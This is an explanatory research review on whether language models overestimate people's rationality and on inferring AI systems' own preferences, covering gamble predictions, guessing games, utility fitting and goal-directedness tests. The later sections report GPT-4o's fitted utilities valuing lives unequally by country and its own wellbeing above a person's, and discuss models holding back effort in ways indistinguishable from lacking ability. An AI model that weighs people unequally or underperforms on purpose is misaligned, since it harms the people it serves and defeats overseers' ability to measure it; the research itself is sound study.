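The first test used 9,831 choices between two gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. At least 15 people had answered each one. Someone who cares only about average winnings will take the gamble with the higher *expected value*, found by multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the results. Real people tend to take risks for a small chance of a gain, but avoid even a small chance of a loss.

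The researchers asked the models which gamble a person would choose. The table shows correlations for predictions the models made after reasoning step by step.

| Predictions by | Correlation with the higher expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |

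People's real choices correlated with expected value at only 0.48. The error figures published with these correlations imply that GPT-4o predicted the option with the higher expected value in about 97% of the problems, while people favoured it in about 74%.

GPT-4o's predictions are therefore very unlikely to have been more accurate than the simple rule that everyone maximizes expected value. Although 0.61 is higher than 0.48, the two figures don't seem comparable, because the 0.48 appears to reflect only which gamble people favoured, whereas the 0.61 also reflects how many of them chose it.

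When the models answered without reasoning first, their choices were less rational but no more like people's. GPT-4o's correlation with expected value fell to 0.28, and its correlation with people's choices fell to 0.48. The researchers also fitted 18 theories of choice to the answers GPT-4 Turbo gave without reasoning. The theory that fit best describes a person who usually weighs probabilities correctly but sometimes ignores them.

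Liu and colleagues suggest that language models overestimate how rational people are because editing removes many mistakes from the text the models learn from. The prompt may also have contributed, since it stated that the person's goal was to maximize the dollars received.

### Inferring preferences from choices

The second test ran in the opposite direction, from choices to preferences. It used an experiment by Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), who showed people 47 choices that someone else had made between groups of candies. The chosen group always included one particular candy, and people ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked that candy. Another version replaced the candies with electric shocks.

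To see what a Bayesian observer would infer, suppose each candy is worth 1 or 3 to the chooser, with equal odds, and each shock is worth −1 or −3. The value of a group is the sum of its items' values, and the chooser follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1.

| The chooser takes one item instead of | Chance that the candy is worth 3 | Chance that the shock is worth −1 |
|---|---|---|
| One other item | 69% | 69% |
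| Two other items together | 78% | 57% |
| Four other items together | 86% | 51% |

Giving up four candies to get one suggests that a person strongly likes that one, whereas accepting one shock to avoid four suggests almost nothing about how they feel about that shock, because nearly anyone would do the same.

People's rankings followed this kind of reasoning closely, correlating with the Bayesian models at up to 0.98 for candies and 0.93 for shocks. Liu and colleagues had the language models compare the same 47 choices two at a time. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its ranking correlated with people's at 0.97 for candies and 0.87 for shocks.

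GPT-4o interprets people's choices much as people do, but it predicts those choices badly. Like people, it assumes that others are more rational than they are. This error is hard to notice because a person who checks the model's inferences will usually agree with them.

Like the maze experiments, this one does not test whether observers' inferences are right. A ranking also does not show how reliable observers think the chooser is, because raising β from 1 to 3 would change the percentages in the table but not the order of either column.

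Liu and colleagues also did not ask people to predict others' choices between the gambles. They cite Faro and Rottenstreich (2006), who found that people expect others to share the usual attitudes to risk, but in a weaker form. If so, people's predictions would fall between real choices and expected value, and GPT-4o may overestimate people's rationality more than people do.

### Guessing what other players will guess

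In a number-guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who thinks the others will guess at random expects an average of 50 and picks 33. Economists call this *level-1* reasoning. A level-2 player expects everyone else to pick 33 and so picks 22. A level-k player picks 50 × (2/3)ᵏ, which approaches 0 as k grows. A low guess suggests that the player expects the others to reason through many steps.

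In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models from 2024 play 16 versions of this game that earlier researchers had run with people. They concluded that all the models except Llama treated their opponents as more sophisticated than human players do. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* adds that models often lose because they play "too smart".

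The evidence for this is mixed. The models guessed lower than people, but the average person's guess is too high to win. The table compares the models' average guesses with the number that would have won against the people in four of the original experiments, ignoring the small effect of the model's own guess.

| Opponents and target | People's average guess | Winning number | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
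|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, half the average | 27.1 | 13.5 | 16.9 | 10.3 | 13.4 |
| Students, two thirds | 36.7 | 24.5 | 21.2 | 17.8 | 9.8 |
| First-year economics students, two thirds | 29.3 | 19.5 | 23.7 | 22.8 | 13.5 |
| Game theory conference audiences, two thirds | 19.0 | 12.7 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 2.7 |

All three models overestimated how rational the conference audiences were, but GPT-4o and Claude underestimated the first-year economics students. In the second row, GPT-4o's average guess was about 3 below the winning number, while the students' average guess was 12 above it.

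The guesses are also an imperfect measure of what the models expected. The prompt described each model as having the same skills and knowledge as its opponents, so the model may have been role-playing. With only two players, the lower number always wins, so 0 is the best guess whatever the opponent does. None of the models consistently chose 0, which suggests some of their higher guesses came from poor reasoning rather than low expectations of their opponents.

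Kader and Lee (2025) found in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* that two models trained to reason at length, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet in its reasoning mode, reasoned more steps ahead than human players. Reasoning more steps ahead helps only if the other players do so too. Suppose the goal is to guess two-thirds of the average, and 40% of the group guess at random while 60% pick 33. The average is then about 40 and the best guess is about 27, so a level-3 player who picks 15 will probably lose.

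People seem to hold a similar belief about the models. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) cites an experiment in which people guessed significantly lower numbers against language models than against other people.

In the working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) argues that a language model plays at a fixed depth of reasoning that it associates with the type of game. Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of models from 2024. In the guessing game, each size concentrated on one or two numbers, whereas people's guesses were spread over several levels. Making the models' answers more random widened the spread around those numbers but did not reproduce people's mixture of levels. Larger models generally guessed lower, but the model with 3 billion parameters was an exception, and the largest, with 32 billion, kept guessing about 44.

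Teo also tested a game in which four players repeatedly decide how many tokens to put into a shared pot. People's contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens each round, while the models' rose slightly on average. This fits the idea that the models did not revise their expectations of the other players. But Kader and Lee found that the models they tested learned to reason further ahead when they received feedback over ten rounds of the guessing game, so a fixed depth of reasoning may be a limitation of the smaller Qwen models.

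### Models released in 2026

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 20 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT 5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, predict people's behaviour. The models also played the guessing game against records of human players. The best models, including GPT-4.1, won 17% of their games. The newest models did no better, with Claude Opus 5 winning 16% and GPT 5.6 Sol 10%. These win rates do not show whether the losing guesses were too low or too high.

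On the benchmark, the models more clearly underestimated how much people differ from one another. Across nine tasks, the standard deviation of the leading general-purpose models' predictions was only 53–70% of that of people's real answers. Underestimating this variation is a different mistake from overestimating people's rationality, though a model that predicted everyone would find the best answer would make both.

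People still beat language models in a *Colonel Blotto* tournament, according to *Not Yet* (2026). In this game, players divide limited resources among several contests, and success depends on anticipating how others will divide theirs.

None of these tests repeats the gamble predictions, so they do not show whether the bias that Liu and colleagues measured has shrunk. There is some reason to expect that it has not. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) found that leading reasoning models' choices between gambles correlated with expected value at 0.86 to 1, compared with 0.14 for people's choices. Those were the models' own choices, which the next section covers, rather than predictions about people. But in Liu and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's own choices were almost as close to expected value as its predictions about people. If newer models also expect people to choose as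 they do, they will overestimate people's rationality too.

### Prompting and training on human choices

Changing the prompt can reduce the bias. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of a monkey instead of a person, its predictions became less rational and correlated better with people's choices (0.63, compared with 0.53–0.55 for men and women of various ages). Asking GPT-4o what percentage of people would choose each gamble also lowered its predictions' correlation with expected value, from 0.94 to 0.85, but did not improve their correlation with people's choices.

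In the guessing game, GPT-4o's average guess was 10 when Alekseenko and colleagues described its opponents as having high scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, and 29 when they described the scores as low. Claude's average rose from 7 to 42. Models can evidently represent less rational people, but a user would have to know how irrational to make them. Prompting is also unreliable. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) cites several studies in which neither prompting nor fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) made models behave like people.

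Fine-tuning on records of human choices has worked better. Binz and Schulz (2023) fine-tuned a language model on the collection of gambles that Liu and colleagues later used, and it predicted people's choices about as well as models built for that purpose. The best-known successor is Centaur (Binz et al., 2024; formally published 2025), a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. According to *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), Centaur matched people's behaviour better than Llama 3.1 did, including on tasks outside its training data.

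Step-by-step reasoning doesn't have to make predictions too rational if training rewards the model for predicting people's choices accurately. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes work by Zhu and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to train a model on people's risky choices. The model's written reasoning contributed to its accuracy.

On BehaviorBench, Centaur's predictions had 93% of the standard deviation of people's answers, much closer to the human spread than the general-purpose models' predictions were. It ranked second of 20 at predicting how answers are distributed across a population, but only eighteenth at predicting individuals, and won 4% of its guessing games. Huang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned two other models on about 650,000 examples of human behaviour. Fine-tuning improved predictions of the distribution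 by 46–63%, but of individuals by only 4–12%.

Training on human choices therefore seems to correct much of the bias in predictions about people in general, but this doesn't show that the model can infer what people want. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition. An observer who wants to help still faces the difficulty that Steinhardt and Evans described, because a model can learn that a woman will buy the doughnut without learning whether buying it is a mistake.

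### Letting a language model build the Bayesian model

Another approach uses the language model to set up the problem and Bayes' rule to solve it. Inverse planning usually requires a researcher to specify in advance what an agent might want and believe. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, automate this step for questions about people in stories and videos:

1. A language model extracts what happened and proposes a simple model of the agent, such as one with only a goal.
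2. It suggests a few possible values for each unknown, such as particular goals or beliefs, and discards the unlikely ones.
3. It estimates the probabilities that link them, such as the chance of an action given a goal and a belief. The program combines these by Bayes' rule.
4. If the answer is still too uncertain, the program adds another unknown or considers earlier events. It keeps an addition only if the gain in certainty outweighs a penalty for complexity.

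In one story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey then damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh. Suppose the language model estimates that she would arrange the roses 90% of the time if she thought they were fresh and 5% of the time if she thought they were damaged. If the two beliefs were equally likely beforehand, her action makes it about 95% likely that she thinks the roses are fresh.

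AutoToM averaged 80.9% on five benchmarks. GPT-4o, the language model it used, averaged 63.4% when answering directly. The gain was largest on questions with long descriptions of people's movements, where the score rose from 44.0% to 75.5%. When researchers specified the agent models by hand, the average was slightly higher, at 82.7%.

These results show that explicit Bayesian inference helped GPT-4o keep track of goals and beliefs, but not that it corrects an exaggerated view of people's rationality, because AutoToM still gets the probability of each action from the language model. If Kavya carelessly used damaged roses 30% of the time, the 95% should be only 75%. AutoToM can add goals, beliefs and observations to its model of an agent, but it has no separate variable for how reliably the agent chooses. Its bias toward certain conclusions could make this worse, since assuming people are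 reliable makes almost any action look more informative.

### An assistant that overrates its user

Suppose an assistant sees a woman pay €60 a year to insure a €400 phone that has a 5% chance of breaking each year. The policy pays out €20 a year on average. If the assistant assumes that she weighs probabilities correctly, it will conclude that a broken phone is at least as bad for her as losing €1,200, because 5% of €1,200 is €60. It will then assume that she minds such losses at least three times as much as their price suggests, and buy her a policy that costs €150 a year for a €1,000 laptop with the same risk, although that policy pays out only €50 a year on average.

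But suppose she really minds losing a phone only as much as losing €400, and treats a 5% chance as if it were 15%. People often give small probabilities too much weight like this. The phone policy then seems worth €60 to her, and the laptop policy would seem worth €150. The assistant has correctly predicted what she would have bought, but its choice costs her an average of €100 a year. If it had allowed for her mistake, it could have told her that 19 out of 20 such laptops do not break in a given year and let her decide.

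Her choices at other odds could reveal the assistant's error, but watching her insure more things with a 5% risk would not. If the phone had a 50% chance of breaking, the assistant would expect her to pay at least €600 to insure it, which is more than a new phone costs. If she exaggerates only small chances, she would pay no more than about €200.

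## Inferring the preferences of AI systems from their choices

A language model is easier to study than a person in some ways. Researchers can ask it thousands of questions, repeat a question with one word changed, and start each conversation without the model remembering the last. Researchers have used these advantages to test whether models choose consistently, what they seem to prefer, and how hard they pursue the goals people give them.

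### Tests from economics and psychology

Early studies gave models budgets to divide, as in the consistency tests on people. According to *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026), Chen and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo was more economically rational than people in several kinds of decision and that its choices varied less. As with people, a high consistency score does not mean that the choices were good.

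Bini and colleagues gave 12 models questions that psychologists had used to reveal people's biases. In one pair of questions, most people who have just received $1,000 prefer a certain gain of $500 to a 50% chance of gaining $1,000. But most people who have just received $2,000 prefer a 50% chance of losing $1,000 to a certain loss of $500. In both questions, the choice is between ending up with $1,500 for certain and having an even chance of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000.

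| Questions | Older model | Newer small model | Newer large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: answers matching people's biased preferences, out of 6 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Gemini: correct answers about beliefs, out of 10 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

Bini and colleagues found that more advanced models shared more of people's biases in choosing between options but made fewer mistakes in judging evidence. They suggest that training on human feedback may have taught the models human preferences. Telling a model to act as a rational investor modestly reduced both kinds of bias. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the trend toward human-like biases in choice may not have lasted, because Ge and colleagues found that leading reasoning models' own choices closely followed expected value.

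In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models with questionnaires, reasoning problems and games. They found that larger models were generally more rational, but what counted as rational depended on the test. A model scored higher for betraying the other player in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where betrayal always earns more points, but for achieving good joint results when the game was repeated endlessly. The single-round score assumes that the model cares only about its own points. If it also cared about the other player's points, cooperating could be rational.

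### Fitting a utility to every outcome

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what models prefer across a much wider range of outcomes. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They showed 23 models two events at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times and presented the events in both orders.

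They assumed that the utility of each outcome varies from one answer to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is 50% when the two means are equal. If the mean is 1 for x and 0 for the other option, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. The formula closely resembles the Boltzmann formula but assumes a different distribution for the noise.

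The fitted utilities of larger models more accurately predicted choices that had not been used in the fitting. The largest models had cyclic preferences in fewer than 1% of sampled groups of three outcomes, whereas random preferences would produce cycles in 25%. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

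Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". Their results are good evidence that the models' answers follow a stable pattern. But a model could also answer consistently by predicting what a typical AI assistant would say, much as an actor can in character. On Dennett's view, the model might still have preferences if attributing preferences to it reliably predicted its behaviour, but choices between one-line descriptions are only a small part of that behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues say their method mainly measures stated preferences.

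### How many lives for one life

The most widely disturbing results concern what Mazeika and colleagues call exchange rates. They asked models to compare different numbers of lives saved in different countries, then fitted a curve for each country X:

U(N lives in X) = a ln N + b

Two groups of lives count as equally valuable if their utilities are equal. By this measure, GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States, and its own wellbeing more than that of a middle-class American.

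The logarithm can turn a slight preference into a large exchange rate. Suppose a is the same for two countries, but b is 0.23 higher for the second. With variances of 0.5, the model would choose to save one life in the second country over one in the first only 59% of the time. If a is 1, one life in the second country is worth 1.26 lives in the first. If a is 0.1, it is worth ten. A tenfold exchange rate could therefore mean that the model's choices strongly favour one country, or that they slightly favour it and depend little on how many people are saved.

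### Allowing a neutral answer

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries using two rating scales, only one of which had a neutral point. On the scale without a neutral point, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, as in the original study. On the other scale, it chose "no preference" for every pair.

Critics can take this as evidence that the forced choices created the preference. Defenders of the original result can reply that developers may have trained the model to give the neutral answer. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people more than another's when asked directly. The model could still favour some people in its choices, just as an employer who claims to treat all applicants alike may favour some of them.

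Models' answers to less direct questions are unstable too. Khan and colleagues had five models compare job application letters rewritten to express different cultural values, such as individualism or collectivism. Asking the models to explain their reasoning before giving a rating significantly changed the average ratings on three of the six cultural dimensions tested.

The two findings about countries are compatible if GPT-4o has a weak preference that it expresses only when it has to choose. The forced answers might then predict how it would allocate scarce medicine if it had to, but they would exaggerate the strength of the preference.

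Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found further evidence that models have some strong preferences and many weak ones. They asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, then inferred a second ranking from the models' choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. When they forced a choice in both tests, one large Llama model's two rankings had a correlation of about 0.2. When they let it answer "equal" or "depends" in the first test and ignored those answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7.

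Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well reduced the correlation to around zero or below for many models. Many gave so few definite answers that the researchers had little information for ranking their values, so the low correlation doesn't mean that the models acted against their stated values.

### Option order and wording

An agent can show indifference even when it is forced to choose. Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a car or a sum of money and switched the order of the options.

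| Sum of money | Choice when the money came first | Choice when the car came first |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Car | Car |
| $3,000 | Money | Car |
| $10,000 | Money | Money |

At $3,000, GPT-4o chose whichever option came first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference and count such cases as a 50% chance of choosing each option. Across many models, averaging the two orders this way made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices.

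But averaging can also hide the fact that a model is ignoring the options. If a model always answered "A", the average would make it look indifferent between every pair of outcomes. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had to be excluded from part of the analysis in one later test because its answers were locked to a position. GPT-4o's answers about the car are more informative because they changed sensibly with the amount of money.

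Wording matters too, although how much depends on the measure. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version correlated strongly across seven languages and stayed similar when prompts had typing errors or different option labels. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, translating 18 dilemmas into English shifted eight models' choice rates by about 20 percentage points on average. Utilities for hundreds of outcomes can correlate strongly even if many choices between outcomes of similar utility change, so an observer can trust the broad ranking more than the answer to any one question.

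A single ranking may also be the wrong way to represent a language model's preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a model's choices reflect several rankings. In that case, a change of wording might change which ranking the model uses, and the average ranking might describe none of its choices well.

### Making one option better

A model that prefers a quiet flat to a bicycle should also prefer a quiet flat with a better view to the bicycle. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used this idea to test whether preferences extend sensibly to new cases. They took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote three better and three worse versions of each. They then compared each original and its six variants with 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair, ten in each order.

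A model passed if improving an outcome never made the model less likely to choose it. On average, models passed 59.5% of the time, although they picked the better of two versions of an outcome 97.3% of the time when comparing them directly. The table shows the pass rates for three sizes of GPT-5.4.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
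| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three models, but it lowered the pass rate of another model, GLM-4.5, from 79.5% to 70.7%. The largest of the three was less consistent than the middle one, which counts against a simple rule that coherence rises with scale, although Mazeika and colleagues compared models across a much wider range of ability.

The test counts even one small dip in choice rate among the seven versions as a failure, but a model passes if its choices do not respond to the improvements at all. A model that always answered "A" would choose every version half the time and score 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1%, but its choice rates changed unusually little as the outcomes improved. It also wrote the different versions, which may have helped it. The low scores of other models are therefore better evidence of inconsistency than Claude's high score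 is of consistency.

### Recovering the reward used in training

The utilities above describe a model's answers. IRL could instead be used to look for the reward that shaped those answers during training. Developers often reward a model for responses that people like while penalizing it for moving too far from an earlier version. If this training reaches its optimum, the new model gives response y to prompt x with probability

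P(y | x) ∝ P₀(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y))

Here P₀ is the probability under the earlier version, and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. This is the Boltzmann formula, adjusted for what the model already tended to say.

Suppose training raises the probability that a model apologizes from 10% to 40% and lowers the probability that it makes an excuse from 10% to 5%. The apology has become four times as likely and the excuse half as likely, so the difference between their rewards, multiplied by β, is ln 8, or about 2.1. An observer could not calculate this without the earlier version of the model. If that version had already apologized 40% of the time and made excuses 5% of the time, the same final behaviour would mean that training rewarded the two equally.

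Even with both versions, the observer can't compare rewards across prompts, because adding a constant to every reward for one prompt doesn't affect the model's choices. The calculation also gives the wrong rewards if training stopped before reaching its optimum. A correct calculation would recover only what the developers rewarded, which may differ from what the model pursues in situations training did not cover.

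Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask the broader question of whether any simple goal explains a system's behaviour. They propose calling a policy goal-directed if it is nearly optimal for many sparse reward functions, which reward only a few things. The restriction to sparse functions matters because any behaviour is optimal for a reward function made to fit it.

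### Unable or unwilling

An agent can also fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate ability from effort by testing each ability on its own. They define *goal-directedness* as

(actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result)

The achievable result is what the model would get if it used its abilities fully. A score of 1 means it used them fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

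In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement had a random error of about 10%. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers used its errors in that test to simulate how tall its towers should be.

Suppose the blocks are 6, 7, 9 and 10 cm high. The best tower is 19 cm, and a random one averages 16 cm. Two models each build towers that average 17.4 cm.

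| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual average | 17.4 cm | 17.4 cm |
| Achievable average, given its separate test | 18.8 cm | 17.4 cm |
| Goal-directedness | 1.4 / 2.8 = 0.5 | 1.4 / 1.4 = 1 |

An observer who saw only the towers could not tell the models apart. The separate test suggests that model B performed as well as it could, while model A could have done better.

But the test measures ability only if the model tries. If model A had measured just as carelessly when estimating a single block, its achievable average might also have been 17.4 cm, and its score would have risen to 1. On this test, a model that holds back on every task looks the same as one that lacks the ability. Everitt and colleagues therefore have to assume that models need less motivation for a small task than for a large one.

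In tests of eight models on four tasks with blocks in March and April 2025, most models did not use their abilities fully, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, then built a poor tower without doing so. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell well short of what it could achieve.

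A low score could also mean that a model lacks an ability the separate tests didn't measure, such as combining the steps or coping with a long conversation. The models' written reasoning showed that they nearly always knew which steps to take. Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the steps one at a time in a single conversation than when they attempted the whole task, so the conversation's length explains only part of the shortfall.

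A competing goal is harder to rule out. Developers may have trained the models to finish quickly or keep their answers short. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing one of those goals efficiently, and would then score low only because the observer assumed it had a different goal.

Another way to separate ability from willingness is to keep the task the same and change its stated purpose. Suppose a model completed 60% of coding tasks when told they were for one project, but only 40% of equally hard tasks when told they were for another. A lack of coding ability would not explain that gap.

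Researchers can also look for goals inside a model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behaviour with probes, which are simple programs trained to read information from a model's internal activity. If an agent fails to reach a goal but a probe can read the goal's location from the agent's internal activity, the agent probably didn't fail for lack of that information. But the probe can't show whether the agent was trying to reach the goal.

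### What people expect from AI opponents

People also judge how rational AI systems are. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a three-player game of guessing two thirds of the average for a £3 prize. Each student played against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude.

The students guessed 29 on average against people and 23 against the language models. The share who guessed 0, which is the best guess if everyone reasons perfectly, rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. Of the 11 students who guessed 0 against the models, six said they expected the models to work out that answer, and four expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number and sharing the prize.

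Both models had chosen 50. The students had greatly overestimated them, but the mistake made little difference because any guess below 50 would have won.

All the students played against people first, so some may have guessed lower against the models because they had spent more time thinking about the game. In three of the four sessions, students had already played several other versions before the relevant game against people. Among those 54 students, the difference was only 4.1 points and was not statistically significant. The experiment used ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, but the students' expectations would better fit the reasoning models that Kader and Lee tested.
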